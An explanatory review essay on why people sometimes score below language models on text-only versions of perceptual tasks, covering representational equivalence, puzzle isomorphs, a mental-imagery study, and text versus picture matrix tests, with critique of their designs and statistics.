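# Human baselines on text-only versions of perceptual tasks: why people can score below language models, and what that says about the test

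## What a human baseline is, and what changes when a scene is put into words

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark under stated conditions, and researchers use it as a reference for the scores of AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The first language models accepted and produced only text. Many now also accept images and sound, but a good number of benchmarks still use words, symbols or numbers to represent what a person would ordinarily see or hear. For example, a benchmark might describe a room's furniture in a paragraph or represent a grid of coloured squares as rows of digits. These text-only versions let designers test a model's spatial or social reasoning without also testing its ability to interpret images.

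Giving people the same text as the model seems fair, but people who could find their way around a room at a glance can make mistakes when they have only a paragraph describing it, sometimes more than the model makes. The strongest models have outscored people at imagining shapes from verbal instructions, and have matched or beaten them on grid puzzles that the people saw as pictures and the models received as numbers. A lower human score may mean that the model is better at the ability the benchmark is named after, but it may also mean that a paragraph is a poor way to show people a room.

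In psychology, the modality of a task is the channel it comes in, such as text, image, audio or video. The construct is the ability the designers want to measure, such as spatial reasoning or working out what other people believe. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect the construct and not something else, like reading stamina. Performance is the score somebody gets, while competence is the underlying ability the score is supposed to show. A taxi driver who knows a city thoroughly may still do badly on a written quiz about the order of its junctions. A high score can also come from a shortcut in the questions rather than from competence.

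Construct validity also depends on who takes the test. A text-only test of spatial reasoning might measure that ability fairly well in a model, but in people it might mostly measure how much they can hold in working memory.

### Informational and computational equivalence

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compare presenting the same problem as a picture and as sentences. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a solver can infer all the information in each one from the other. Computational equivalence also requires that any inference a solver can draw quickly and easily from the information given explicitly in one representation is quick and easy to draw from the other, and vice versa. The idea came out of a 1970s dispute over whether the mind contains anything like images. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence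 but computational differences?*, recounts that Herbert Simon hoped to settle that dispute with an analogy from computing, where a programmer can encode the same data in several ways, each suited to different processing.

Larkin and Simon concede that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms. How easy an inference is depends on which operations the solver has available and how fast they run. The three operations they describe are searching for the relevant items, recognising that they fit a rule, and applying the rule to infer something new. In a text, the items are in a single sequence, so the solver may have to search the whole sequence, and two related facts can be far apart. A diagram stores information by location, and everything needed for the next step is often in one place.

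Putting a scene into words impairs recognition at least as much as search. People given a table of x and y coordinates will not readily notice a smooth curve or a maximum, though both are obvious on a graph. Similarly, a geometry problem may describe a line crossing two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles this creates. Anyone who draws the three lines can see all eight without having to work them out.

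Inference, or applying the rule, depends much less on the format. This matters for interpreting scores, because "reasoning" in a benchmark's title usually refers to this last step, and a person reading the text-only version may run into trouble well before reaching it.

Two further observations in the same paper bear on human baselines. Larkin and Simon analyse a mechanics problem, stated in words, with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, and remark that everyone they had watched attempt it made a sketch with pencil and paper. People tend to convert a bad format into a better one if the rules of the test allow it. Larkin and Simon also observe that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing the language and both alphabets. Recognition is specific to the form in which a person learned it, and training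 in a new form takes time.

Since ease depends on the solver's operations, two formats can be computationally equivalent for one solver and differ greatly in difficulty for another. Larkin and Simon's analysis allowed the solver to be a human or a computer. A language model is trained largely on long sequences of symbols, so it is reasonable to guess that it loses less than a person does when a picture becomes a list, but only an experiment can confirm this for a given task and model.

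### Number scrabble

Simon used a small game to show how much can change while the information stays the same. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeating any. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins.

Suppose one player holds 2, 4 and 6. To find a threat from the list of numbers alone, the player has to add each pair, subtract the total from 15, and check whether the remainder is a number still on the table. The pair 2 and 4 leaves 9, 2 and 6 leaves 7, and 4 and 6 leaves 5, so any of those three numbers would win if it is free. The player must then do the same for the opponent's numbers and, to plan a move ahead, repeat all of these checks for every number either side might take next. Of the 84 ways to choose three numbers out of nine, eight sum to 15, and the list doesn't show which eight.

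Now arrange the same numbers in a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and these eight lines are exactly the eight winning triples, so the game is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The player with 2, 4 and 6 holds three corners, with gaps at 7 on the top edge, 9 on the left edge and 5 in the centre of the diagonal. A competent opponent will have taken 9 as soon as the player held 2 and 4, but cannot block both 5 and 7 in one move. Most people who played the game as children see this at once.

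The list and the square are informationally equivalent, since anyone can build either from the other, but for a person they are far from computationally equivalent. A computer program that checks all eight triples at every turn would do almost the same amount of work with either one.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, measured the effect on 90 undergraduates. One version of the game used circles in a grid, and another used the numbers and the sum of 15. The third used large circles containing small coloured ones, and a player won by taking three large circles that shared a colour. Each student played two of the versions against a computer, which always moved first and played so that students could draw only by taking two of the grid's corners, or their equivalents, with their first two moves. Students played until they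 had drawn ten games in a row. Among students on their first version, those with the numbers needed significantly more games than those with the colours. The grid was the easiest version, though the difference between it and the colours was marginal. Students with the numbers were also the most likely to repeat one fixed sequence of moves, without noticing that other even numbers would have worked equally well.

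The numbers stayed on the screen throughout, marked by owner, so nobody had to remember who held what. But the students couldn't see the structure of the game. In the grid, a player can see that the centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two. The number 5 also belongs to four winning triples, but a player finds that out only by working through many sums.

Students who had just mastered noughts and crosses did not learn the number game significantly faster than students who started with the number game. With fifteen people in each group, the study could have detected only a large benefit. The students who learned noughts and crosses first had drawn ten games in a row using the right strategy, but nobody had told them that the number game was the same game. A low score on the number version would have been a poor measure of their skill at noughts and crosses.

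### How far versions of one puzzle can differ

The Tower of Hanoi gives a better idea of how large such effects can be. In this puzzle, the solver moves three disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have rewritten it as stories about monsters holding globes. In one version, Monster Change, each monster stands for a disk and the size of its globe stands for a peg, so a move changes the size of a globe. Rules of etiquette reproduce the original restrictions. The legal moves and the shortest solution match those of the original puzzle.

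Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared a range of these versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs. Hayes and Simon had earlier reported average times of under two minutes for the disks and about half an hour for Monster Change (1977).

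Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the gap by memory load. With disks and pegs, people can see at a glance whether a move is legal. In the monster stories, they have to compare globes in different places, and in Monster Change they also have to imagine a globe at its new size and remember that image while comparing it with the others. Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model of the solver can hold about five items in memory, and the rules of the harder version take up most of that space before planning begins. The way people solved the problems fits this account. At first they moved slowly, and they ended this phase as far from the goal as they had started. Once the rules had become routine, they finished in about a minute with quick, nearly faultless moves, at much the same speed in every version. The difference between versions therefore came almost entirely from the time people took to learn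 the rules. A ten-minute limit would have made people who could plan well appear to have a large planning deficit.

In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) question whether memory explains the difficulty. Students who clicked on monsters and globes on a computer screen solved Monster Change in about half the time of students with pencil and paper. A memory account would also predict this benefit, because the screen keeps track of the globes. But Lewis and Spoor point out that Kotovsky and his co-authors had already tried physical monsters with inflatable balloons, which also kept track of everything but did little for untrained solvers. They argue that people have no ready mental model of the problem, because ordinary objects do not change size on request, and that an easy-to-use display does the simulation for them. The experiment is weak evidence for choosing between the accounts,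 because the pencil-and-paper group had only six members and averaged 42 minutes, while Kotovsky's comparable group had needed 14. On either account, something outside the head helped the solvers. The usual term is external memory, which covers paper for a person and, for a model, the prompt, the record of earlier moves and its own written reasoning.

Text need not be a handicap, however. In experiments that Holly Taylor and Barbara Tversky published in 1992, people read descriptions of places such as a town or a convention centre. Some descriptions gave a view from above, with compass directions, and others followed a route, with left and right turns. Afterwards the readers could draw largely accurate maps. They could also answer questions about spatial relations the text had not stated, and they were about as fast and accurate when a question used the other viewpoint as when it used the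 one they had read. They seem to have built a spatial model much like the one they would have got from a map. The descriptions were orderly, though, and the readers had time to study them. If people do very badly on a layout described in words, a general inability to think spatially from text is therefore not an adequate explanation.

### What a description leaves out and what it supplies

Unlike the descriptions considered so far, a description of a real scene seldom contains all the information in the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of what language does to perception, treats words as lossy compression. The word "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, but the word works only because speaker and listener already share a rough idea of cars. One study in the review found between 5 and 13 measurably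 different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else had the same one. Two people reading the same description may therefore be solving slightly different problems.

A description also spares the solver some perceptual work, because its writer has already looked at the scene, picked out and named the objects, and decided which relations to mention.

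Experiments that replace images with captions show how much this help can raise a model's score. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that accepted images at the time, to write detailed general captions for the pictures in three benchmarks, without regard to the questions. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered from the captions alone. On MMBench, a popular test of image understanding, it scored 5.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4V did with the pictures. On MMMU, which has university-level questions with figures, it reached 47.2%, some way behind GPT-4V but well above guessing. On the BLINK benchmark, it scored at chance. Fu and colleagues had designed that benchmark around judgements that are hard to put into words, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. With the pictures, people scored 95.70% on it and GPT-4V scored 51.26%, while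 guessing would give 38.09%.

These models are long out of date, but the method has survived them. In May 2026 Harvey Fu, Yang, Chang and colleagues, in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, ran eight openly available models on nine benchmarks, with the picture, with a short caption in its place, and with no useful picture at all. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the caption did as well as the picture or better. Their measure of how far a caption can stand in for an image is

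(accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image,

which is zero when the two are interchangeable and negative when the caption wins.

A good score from captions does not always mean that the caption has done the seeing, because some questions need no seeing. On MMMU the models averaged 46.5% with the picture and 42.7% with nothing, so there was little for a caption to replace. SPARKLE-Basic is more telling. Its questions concern the distances between labelled points in a synthetic scene, and the average fell from 56.5% to 20.9% when the picture disappeared. The models needed the visual information, then, and they did slightly better on average when it came in words. One reservation is that a single model of middling size wrote all the captions, so the smallest models in the study were borrowing the eyes of a much larger one. (Three of the nine benchmarks are best left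 out of the argument, since accuracy on them stayed under 10% even with the picture.)

The study also includes a caption that misdescribes its scene. A small yellow cube stands partly hidden behind another cube, and the caption mentions a mostly obscured yellow object that "appears cylindrical or rounded". When asked for the object's shape, the model answered correctly from the picture but said "cylinder" from the caption. Its reasoning from the caption was sound, but the caption had a wrong guess in place of the object's actual shape.

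Putting a scene into words can therefore lower human scores while raising a model's. A person looking at a scene takes in the objects and their relations with almost no effort, so a text that names them saves little work, and the reader has to rebuild the layout and keep it in mind. A model with weak vision and strong command of text can skip its hardest step. The caption experiments had no human readers, so they establish only the effect on models.

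### Possible causes of a low human score

People may do worse than a model on a text-only version for several reasons, often more than one at a time. The description may leave out information that the scene contained, although a model given the same words lacks it too. The format may scatter the information, as in number scrabble. People may have to hold more in memory than they can manage, particularly if they hear the material once or cannot turn back, while the model has the entire text in its prompt. The rules may forbid aids that people would normally use, such as a pencil. The notation may be unfamiliar to people who would read it fluently after an hour's practice. The sample may also skew the average, which a few tired or poorly paid volunteers can lower and a handful of experts can raise. BLINK took its human score on the IQ-test-style puzzles from its own authors and warns that the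 score may not be typical. The scoring rule may reject sensible answers that differ from the key, or reward a style of answer that models produce more readily. A real difference in the construct becomes the natural explanation only once these have been ruled out. The most direct way to isolate the effect of format is a crossed design, in which both people and models take the task in every format, but few published comparisons have one.

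## Imagining shapes from spoken instructions

One comparison in which language models outscored people uses a mental imagery task from the 1980s. The experimenter asks the participant to imagine a capital letter D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J below it, and then asks what the result looks like. The turned D is a dome, with its curved side on top and its straight side flat underneath. The J hangs from the middle of the flat side with its hook at the bottom, so the whole figure looks like an umbrella.

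Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, devised items of this kind to answer an earlier experiment. In 1985, Chambers and Reisberg had shown people ambiguous drawings, such as a duck that also looks like a rabbit, and asked them to find the second animal in a mental image of the drawing. Nobody could, although people did find it after drawing the figure from memory and looking at their drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image is only an interpretation, with no uninterpreted shape that a person could see differently. Finke and colleagues replied that only the geometry of the letters D and J suggests an umbrella, not their meaning, so anyone who arrives at "umbrella" must have kept the geometry in mind.

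A participant might also guess the object from its parts, so Finke and colleagues had 12 students work through six items and guess the object after every step. Nobody named the right object after the first step, and only three of the 72 guesses after the second step were right. The students also drew what they had imagined. The drawing was correct in two thirds of the trials, and in just under half of those the student had already named the intended object from the image alone. Ten of the 11 students who correctly assembled the umbrella also named it, as did eight of the nine who correctly assembled a musical note. None of the ten correct assemblies of a yield sign or a clock face led to the right name.

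### Sixty items for people and models

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave the task to language models and a new human sample. They reworded 12 items from the 1989 study for clarity and wrote 48 new ones, so that models could not simply recall the answers from their training data. In one new item, two lowercase o's are pressed together, with a third o on top and a v underneath, and the result resembles a bunch of balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. In one of the hardest, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

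The participants were 100 adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language and were paid to take part through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each got 15 of the 60 items at random, which made 1,500 answers in total and 21 to 27 per item. They listened to recordings of the instructions, because McCarty and Morales worried that a printed "d" would influence the shape of the "d" people imagined. The speaker identified letters with phrases like "a B, as in Bravo", and people could replay the recordings as often as they liked. Participants were told not to draw or use other visual aids, although nobody can enforce such a rule in an online survey.

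The models received the instructions as written text, while people heard them. McCarty and Morales describe the human task as exactly the same, but only the wording was the same, and the modality and available aids differed. People could replay the instructions as often as they liked, so nobody had to fail an item because they missed an instruction. They still had to hold the half-finished figure in their heads.

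Inattentive volunteers probably don't explain the human score. In the first version of the paper, people got 63% of the maximum score on the 12 older items, compared with 56.1% for participants in the 1989 study. The wording and grading had changed since 1989, so this does not show that the new sample was better, but there is no sign that it was worse. On the 48 new items, some deliberately harder, people got 52.6%.

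### Grading the answers

Participants could answer with any word or phrase, so somebody had to judge whether, for example, "ice cream" was as good an answer as "balloons". McCarty and Morales recruited another 376 people on Prolific to rate the answers. Each rater saw an answer beside a picture of the intended figure and judged how well the picture represented the answer, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely"). Nearly every answer had five raters.

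The raters turned out to be too kind to literal answers. If the instructions put a b against a d, some answers were just "bd", which describes the parts without recognising any new object, and the raters gave these high marks. They went on doing so after McCarty and Morales told them not to. McCarty and Morales therefore graded all 1,911 valid answers themselves and combined the two sets of grades:

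final grade = ½ × (mean of the raters' grades) + ½ × (mean of the authors' grades)

Each author's grade counts for a quarter of the final grade, and each of the five raters' grades counts for a tenth. If the raters give an answer 2.4 on average and both authors give it a 5, the final grade is 3.7, which is well above the middle of the scale even though the raters thought the answer rather poor.

This dealt with the "bd" problem but created another. McCarty and Morales knew the intended answer to every item, and they think this is probably part of the reason they gave the top grade noticeably more often than the raters did. Someone who has a butterfly in mind may be more generous to "moth" than to an unrelated answer that fits the shape equally well. If models and people differ in how often they give the expected answer rather than a sensible alternative, the grades will be biased towards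 whichever group gives it more often.

McCarty and Morales also do not say whether they could see which answers came from people or models. They graded each distinct answer only once, so a person and a model who both wrote "umbrella" got the same grade, which gives some protection against bias. Other answers came only from people or only from models, and their phrasing may have revealed the source. Any resulting bias could have favoured either group. The public dataset separates the raters' grades from the authors', so anyone can repeat the comparison with the raters' grades alone.

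### The scores

McCarty and Morales later revised the paper and added Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. The table gives the mean grades from the revised version. The o3 models and GPT-5 are OpenAI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The "effort" setting controls how much of this they do.

| Who took the test | Mean grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
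| GPT-5, high effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 2.04 |

The human mean is just below "Moderately", and the best model falls between "Moderately" and "A lot". Many other models did worse than people. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 or 13 percentage points below the human average, and Claude Opus 4.1 roughly matched it.

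The evidence for o3's lead is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. McCarty and Morales write that the o3 family outperformed humans "across the board". The p-value for o3 against people is .0067, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were really equal. But many comparisons will produce a few such gaps by chance, so McCarty and Morales had set a stricter threshold of .0028, which this result does not meet.

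In the first version, the p-value for o3 was below .00001. That version's confidence intervals match a calculation that treats each answer as five separate yes-or-no observations, one for each point on the scale. The points given to a single answer are not independent, so this method makes the results look much more precise than they are.

People also replied "I don't know" or something similar 54 times, while the models never did. These replies make little difference to the result. Even if they all scored zero, leaving them out would raise the human mean only from 2.85 to about 2.96.

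### No pencil for people, written reasoning for models

The ban on drawing makes sense in a study of mental imagery, because a person who sketches the D and the J can see the umbrella and no longer has to imagine it. Chambers and Reisberg had already shown how much a drawing can change what people recognise.

The models could use their written reasoning as external memory, which people had to do without. GPT-5, for example, can write that the flat side of the D is now at the bottom and refer back to that sentence when it attaches the J.

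The scores depend heavily on how much of this reasoning the model does. GPT-5 scored half a point above the human mean at high effort and about a third of a point below it at low effort. A reader who saw only the low-effort result would conclude that people are better at the task. In the first version of the paper, o3 similarly led people by 9.4 percentage points at high effort and 1.7 at medium, but trailed them by 0.8 at low.

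The middle of this range is uncertain. McCarty and Morales ran GPT-5 only once at each reduced setting, so each of those means comes from 60 answers. Their first analysis found no significant difference from people at medium effort (p = .12) or low effort (p = .17), even though its method overstated precision. Only the scores at high and minimal effort differed clearly from the human score. GPT-5's score fell at every step, though, so the downward trend is hard to dismiss.

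The effort comparison supports the conclusion that the models' lead depends on written reasoning, whose nearest human equivalent, pencil and paper, was against the rules. It does not establish that people do better when both sides have to work in their heads. Written reasoning gives a model more computation as well as a place to store intermediate results, and reducing the effort takes away both. The people had no paper, but they could think for as long as they wanted, so a model at minimal effort is at a greater disadvantage than a person without a pencil.

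The 1989 study gives some idea of how much drawing on paper might help people. In another of its experiments, 12 students worked through six items each. They first tried to name the object with their eyes closed, then opened their eyes, drew the figure they had imagined, and tried again if they had missed the intended answer. They named the intended object from the image in 27 of the 72 trials (38%) and from the drawing in 23 more, which raised the total to 69%. In 18 trials, a student had imagined the figure correctly but had not named the intended object. In 15 of these, the student named it after drawing the figure.

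Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. Some of the students had already given a reasonable alternative, such as an upside-down umbrella instead of a sailboat, which Finke and colleagues did not count as the intended answer. On the other hand, the students drew only at the end. In 14 trials the figure had gone badly wrong before then, and none of the resulting drawings led to the right name. Sketching after each step might have helped in some of those trials too.

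A good follow-up would give people paper from the start and grade their answers the same way as the models'. If people then beat the best models, that would suggest the original gap came mostly from the difficulty of holding and inspecting a mental image. If they still scored lower, something else would have to explain the gap, perhaps differences in how well people and models follow the instructions or come up with the names graders prefer. The test would no longer measure imagery once people had paper, so this condition would have to be added to the original one rather than replace it. The card-sorting experiments in the next section try a related aid, a record of the person's earlier moves.

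McCarty and Morales also told three of the models to generate an image at the first step and modify it at each later one. The mean for o3 dropped from 3.13 to 2.77, and for GPT-4.1 from 2.12 to 1.93, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 1.91 to 2.04. This is weak evidence about the value of pictures in general, because an image generator that misplaces a letter at the second step can spoil everything that follows. But these models gained little or nothing from the picture tools available to them in 2025.

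### Pictures or propositions in the head

McCarty and Morales mainly wanted to know what the scores mean for a roughly fifty-year-old dispute in psychology. Stephen Kosslyn and others hold that mental images have a picture-like format. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they consist of propositions, which are sentence-like descriptions in an inner language. In his view, people can solve imagery tasks by reasoning from these descriptions, and their impression of looking at an inner picture is little evidence of how the mind solves them.

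Kosslyn's side became dominant. Kirby and Kosslyn, in *Thinking Visually*, considered the in-principle objections settled and wanted to move on to the empirical questions. But Slezak, in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, treated the failures with the duck and rabbit as a fundamental challenge to the pictorial theory and criticised the methods of the 1989 study presented as an answer to them.

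The umbrella task matters to this dispute because Ronald Finke later wrote that such tasks were "virtually impossible" to do without imagery. McCarty and Morales reason that a language model has nothing like a mental picture, so if it can do the task, success doesn't prove that the solver used mental imagery.

That argument is sound if the models really have no picture-like representations, but it doesn't show that people also do without them. A chess program can find a good move by searching millions of positions, which doesn't mean that grandmasters do the same. The models' success removes one piece of evidence that people use mental pictures, without providing much evidence against it.

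Finke, Pinker and Farah had also claimed less in 1989 than Finke did later. They wanted to show that people retain geometric information, and illustrated this with two machines that view a checkerboard through a camera. Both machines store the pattern as a grid of light values and check whether it contains an X. One then erases the grid and the other keeps it. Once the board is gone, only the machine that kept the grid can determine whether the pattern also contained a tilted plus sign. A list of exact coordinates would work just as well, since a list and a grid can contain the same information. If a model solves the umbrella item entirely in text, that result is therefore consistent with the 1989 findings and conflicts only with Finke's later claim.

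Some evidence on how people do the task comes from those with aphantasia, perhaps 1% to 4% of the population, who report no mental imagery. They do almost as well as other people on many imagery tasks and tend to report verbal strategies. McCarty and Morales gave all their participants a questionnaire that scored the vividness of their imagery from 16 to 80. Vividness had a slight negative correlation with performance (r = −0.17), which was not significant. The one person with the minimum vividness score came fifth out of 100, while four of the seven people who scored 75 or more finished 77th or lower.

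The person who came fifth is a striking case, but only one. Each participant answered a different random set of 15 items, and the items varied widely in difficulty, so an individual's rank depended partly on luck. The lack of correlation is more informative, although the same luck would make a weak relationship harder to detect. People also report only the imagery they are conscious of, so somebody with aphantasia might use unconscious images, which would leave the pictorial theory intact.

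McCarty and Morales also discuss the possibility that imagery consists of two abilities. Object imagery represents what things look like, and spatial imagery represents where their parts are. Some support for the distinction comes from work they cite by Martha Farah, a co-author of the 1989 study, on people who lost conscious imagery after brain damage but could still reason about space. If the distinction holds, people with aphantasia could solve the umbrella item through spatial imagery, because it mostly requires knowing where the parts are. A model could solve it if training on text had given it some representation of spatial relations. Neither would have to solve the task purely in words.

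The assumption that the models reason only in language has also become less secure. Many current models learn from images as well as text, which could affect how they process text alone. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports tests of this idea on mental rotation problems written as text. Disturbing one direction in a model's internal activity, which the paper links to vision, reduced accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with an average of about 7 points for random directions disturbed by the same amount. These were not the models that beat people at the umbrella task, and a direction in a network's activity need not resemble a picture. But the finding makes it risky to assume that a model reasons only in words because its input and output are text.

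The quality of the output also can't show whether mental imagery produced it. *Ekphrasis*, a benchmark introduced in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), tests whether an image made from a model's written plan has the intended visual structure. Some plans pass, but the paper cautions that this "is not evidence of private mental imagery".

Mistakes may reveal more about the process than average scores do. McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, a conference poster on the same experiment, report that people and models failed in radically different ways on a large share of the items. The models tended to give the same answer, while people's answers varied more and individual human answers often ranked higher. Sometimes a small error in the imagined figure changed the answer completely. For instance, a balloon with a string and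 a bow becomes a stick person if the proportions are wrong. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment yet. A replication that recorded each intermediate figure could show where people and models begin to diverge.

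## Matrix, memory and card-sorting tests in text and in pictures

The people in the umbrella experiment had to keep everything in their heads, so the experiment could not show how much a written record of their steps would have helped. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) came closer to measuring this with NeuroCognition, a benchmark described in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten language models from 2025, in text and in pictures. Eleven volunteers took two of the tests, a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game, with and without a full list of their earlier moves in view.

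The remaining test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, involves no earlier moves. It has a different problem, which is that its text and picture versions may not be forms of the same test.

### Shapes and letter strings

A Raven matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing. The solver has to work out how the figures change along the rows and down the columns and pick the missing one from eight options. The score is the proportion of correct answers. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

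For the picture version, Haznitrama and colleagues took 140 items from RAVEN, a collection of matrices published in 2019. For the text version, they wrote a program that generated 200 items with a string of characters in each cell. One rule applies to the rows and another to the columns. A rule may fix the length of the strings, require an even number of vowels, put the characters in sorted order or reserve the first position for a digit. In one item, the number of capital vowels rises from two to three to four down a column. Solvers either chose from eight strings or wrote their own, and the program accepted any written answer that followed the rules.

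Nine people answered 15 text items in each format. They did not take the picture version, so for that Haznitrama and colleagues use a human average of 0.814, which they attribute to the 2019 RAVEN paper. In the table, the models' picture scores are averages over RAVEN's seven layouts, with 20 items per layout. Guessing on multiple choice would give 0.125.

| Who took the test | Text, multiple choice | Text, free answer | Pictures, multiple choice |
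|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.430 | 0.444 | 0.814 |
| GPT-5 | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.560 | 0.385 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.10 |

Claude and Grok took this test without written reasoning because they reached their output limits when they used it. Haznitrama and colleagues tested four models both with and without reasoning, and turning it off improved the multiple-choice text scores. However, more reasoning had raised GPT-5's score on the umbrella task.

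Haznitrama and colleagues conclude from results like these that the gap between people and models is "primarily modality-driven", with people doing better on pictures and models on text. The claim about people is weak, because the text items do not describe the pictures. Somebody looking at a column of shapes can see at once that they are getting bigger. To count the capital vowels in "T4Z]LBEBUM6", a reader has to check every character for two properties. (This string is Gemini 3 Pro's answer to the item with the rising number of capital vowels. It contains two, and the rule required four.) People might have done just as badly on pictures with equally fiddly rules, or scored close to 0.814 on a plain description of the RAVEN shapes. The format, the content and the people all changed together, so only a crossed design could separate their effects.

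The paper's defence is that fluid intelligence is by definition independent of modality, so both versions measure the same construct. Even if they do, one version can be much harder than the other, just as two arithmetic tests can differ in difficulty. A difference in average scores therefore does not by itself show an effect of modality.

The other half of the claim, about models, has better support. Models did worse on pictures that people apparently find fairly easy, so the difficulty of the items is unlikely to explain the result. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B did best of the ten models on pictures, but averaged only about 0.49.

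Memory load is also a less convincing explanation here than for the umbrella task, because people could take notes. They still rated their mental effort at 6.5 out of 7.

### What nine people can establish

Before asking why people scored below GPT-5 on the text matrices, it is worth checking whether they really did. The nine multiple-choice scores had a standard deviation of 0.167. A 95% confidence interval for the average is therefore

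0.430 ± 2.306 × 0.167 / √9 ≈ 0.430 ± 0.128

where 2.306 is the multiplier from the t distribution for a sample of nine. The interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.56 and contains GPT-5's 0.540. Nine other volunteers from the same pool could easily have matched the model.

For free answers, the standard deviation of the human scores was 0.183, which gives an interval from about 0.30 to 0.59. GPT-5's score of 0.605 is just above that interval, but it took each of the 200 items only once, so its score is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.07. Allowing for both sources of error, its lead over people is roughly 0.16, plus or minus 0.15. Grok 4 Fast's 0.690 on multiple choice is well above the human interval, so at least one model probably beat people drawn from this pool.

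The choice of interval matters too. Haznitrama and colleagues draw Wilson intervals around the human averages, which are meant for counts of independent yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to all 135 multiple-choice answers, this method gives about 0.35 to 0.51, which would put GPT-5 clearly ahead. But one person's answers are not independent, because somebody who never thinks of counting capitals will get several items wrong for the same reason.

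The test is also short, with only fifteen questions. If nine people each had the same 43% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Much of the wide range in human scores could therefore be chance, although Haznitrama and colleagues take it as a sign that the questions distinguish between people.

### Digit matrices and the dispute over GPT-3

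An earlier text version of the same test stayed closer to the original. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the figures with digits but kept a rule structure similar to that of Raven's standard test. A problem that combines two of their rules might look like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 2 | 5 8 | 4 6 |
| 4 8 | 6 6 | 5 2 |
| 5 6 | 7 2 | ? |

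The left digit in each column rises by one from row to row, and the right digits in each row are 2, 6 and 8 in some order. The missing cell is therefore 6 8.

GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI model, did better on these problems than 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds of giving a correct free-response answer were 1.88 times theirs, and it scored higher on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. Excluding three other students, whose answers were almost all wrong and looked random, raised the human average, so it cannot explain GPT-3's lead.

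Webb and colleagues also compared their students with 80 people who had taken the original picture test in another team's study. Error rates were very similar, and the same types of problem were hard in both. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were again different people, but it fits the idea that replacing shapes with digits has little effect on people's performance as long as the rules stay the same. It also makes the content of the letter strings a more likely explanation than the switch to text for the 0.430 and 0.444 in NeuroCognition.

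Webb and colleagues point out that the digits, much like a caption, also removed the need for GPT-3 to pick out objects and their attributes.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, questioned what GPT-3's win meant. They argued that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data, and that nobody had established that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a language model. Their experiment used letter strings, another task from the original study. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order above each problem, and in some problems also required a jump of two letters instead of one. The 121 students who took part remained accurate. On four of the six types of problem, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% with the shuffled alphabet and the longer jump. It coped with the other two, which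 required it only to delete a repeated letter or put given letters in order, without supplying a new letter.

They also argued more generally that scoring above or below a human reference group is poor evidence about whether an ability exists. Adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, for example, but nobody would infer that children cannot reason by analogy.

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu noted that they had invented the digit matrices for their original study, so the problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Hodel and West had not tested these matrices. Webb and colleagues argued that the shuffled-alphabet problems require counting, because a solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count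 badly. They tested this with GPT-4, which did worse than people on its own but came close to human accuracy when it could write and run code. It used the code only to look up the positions of letters.

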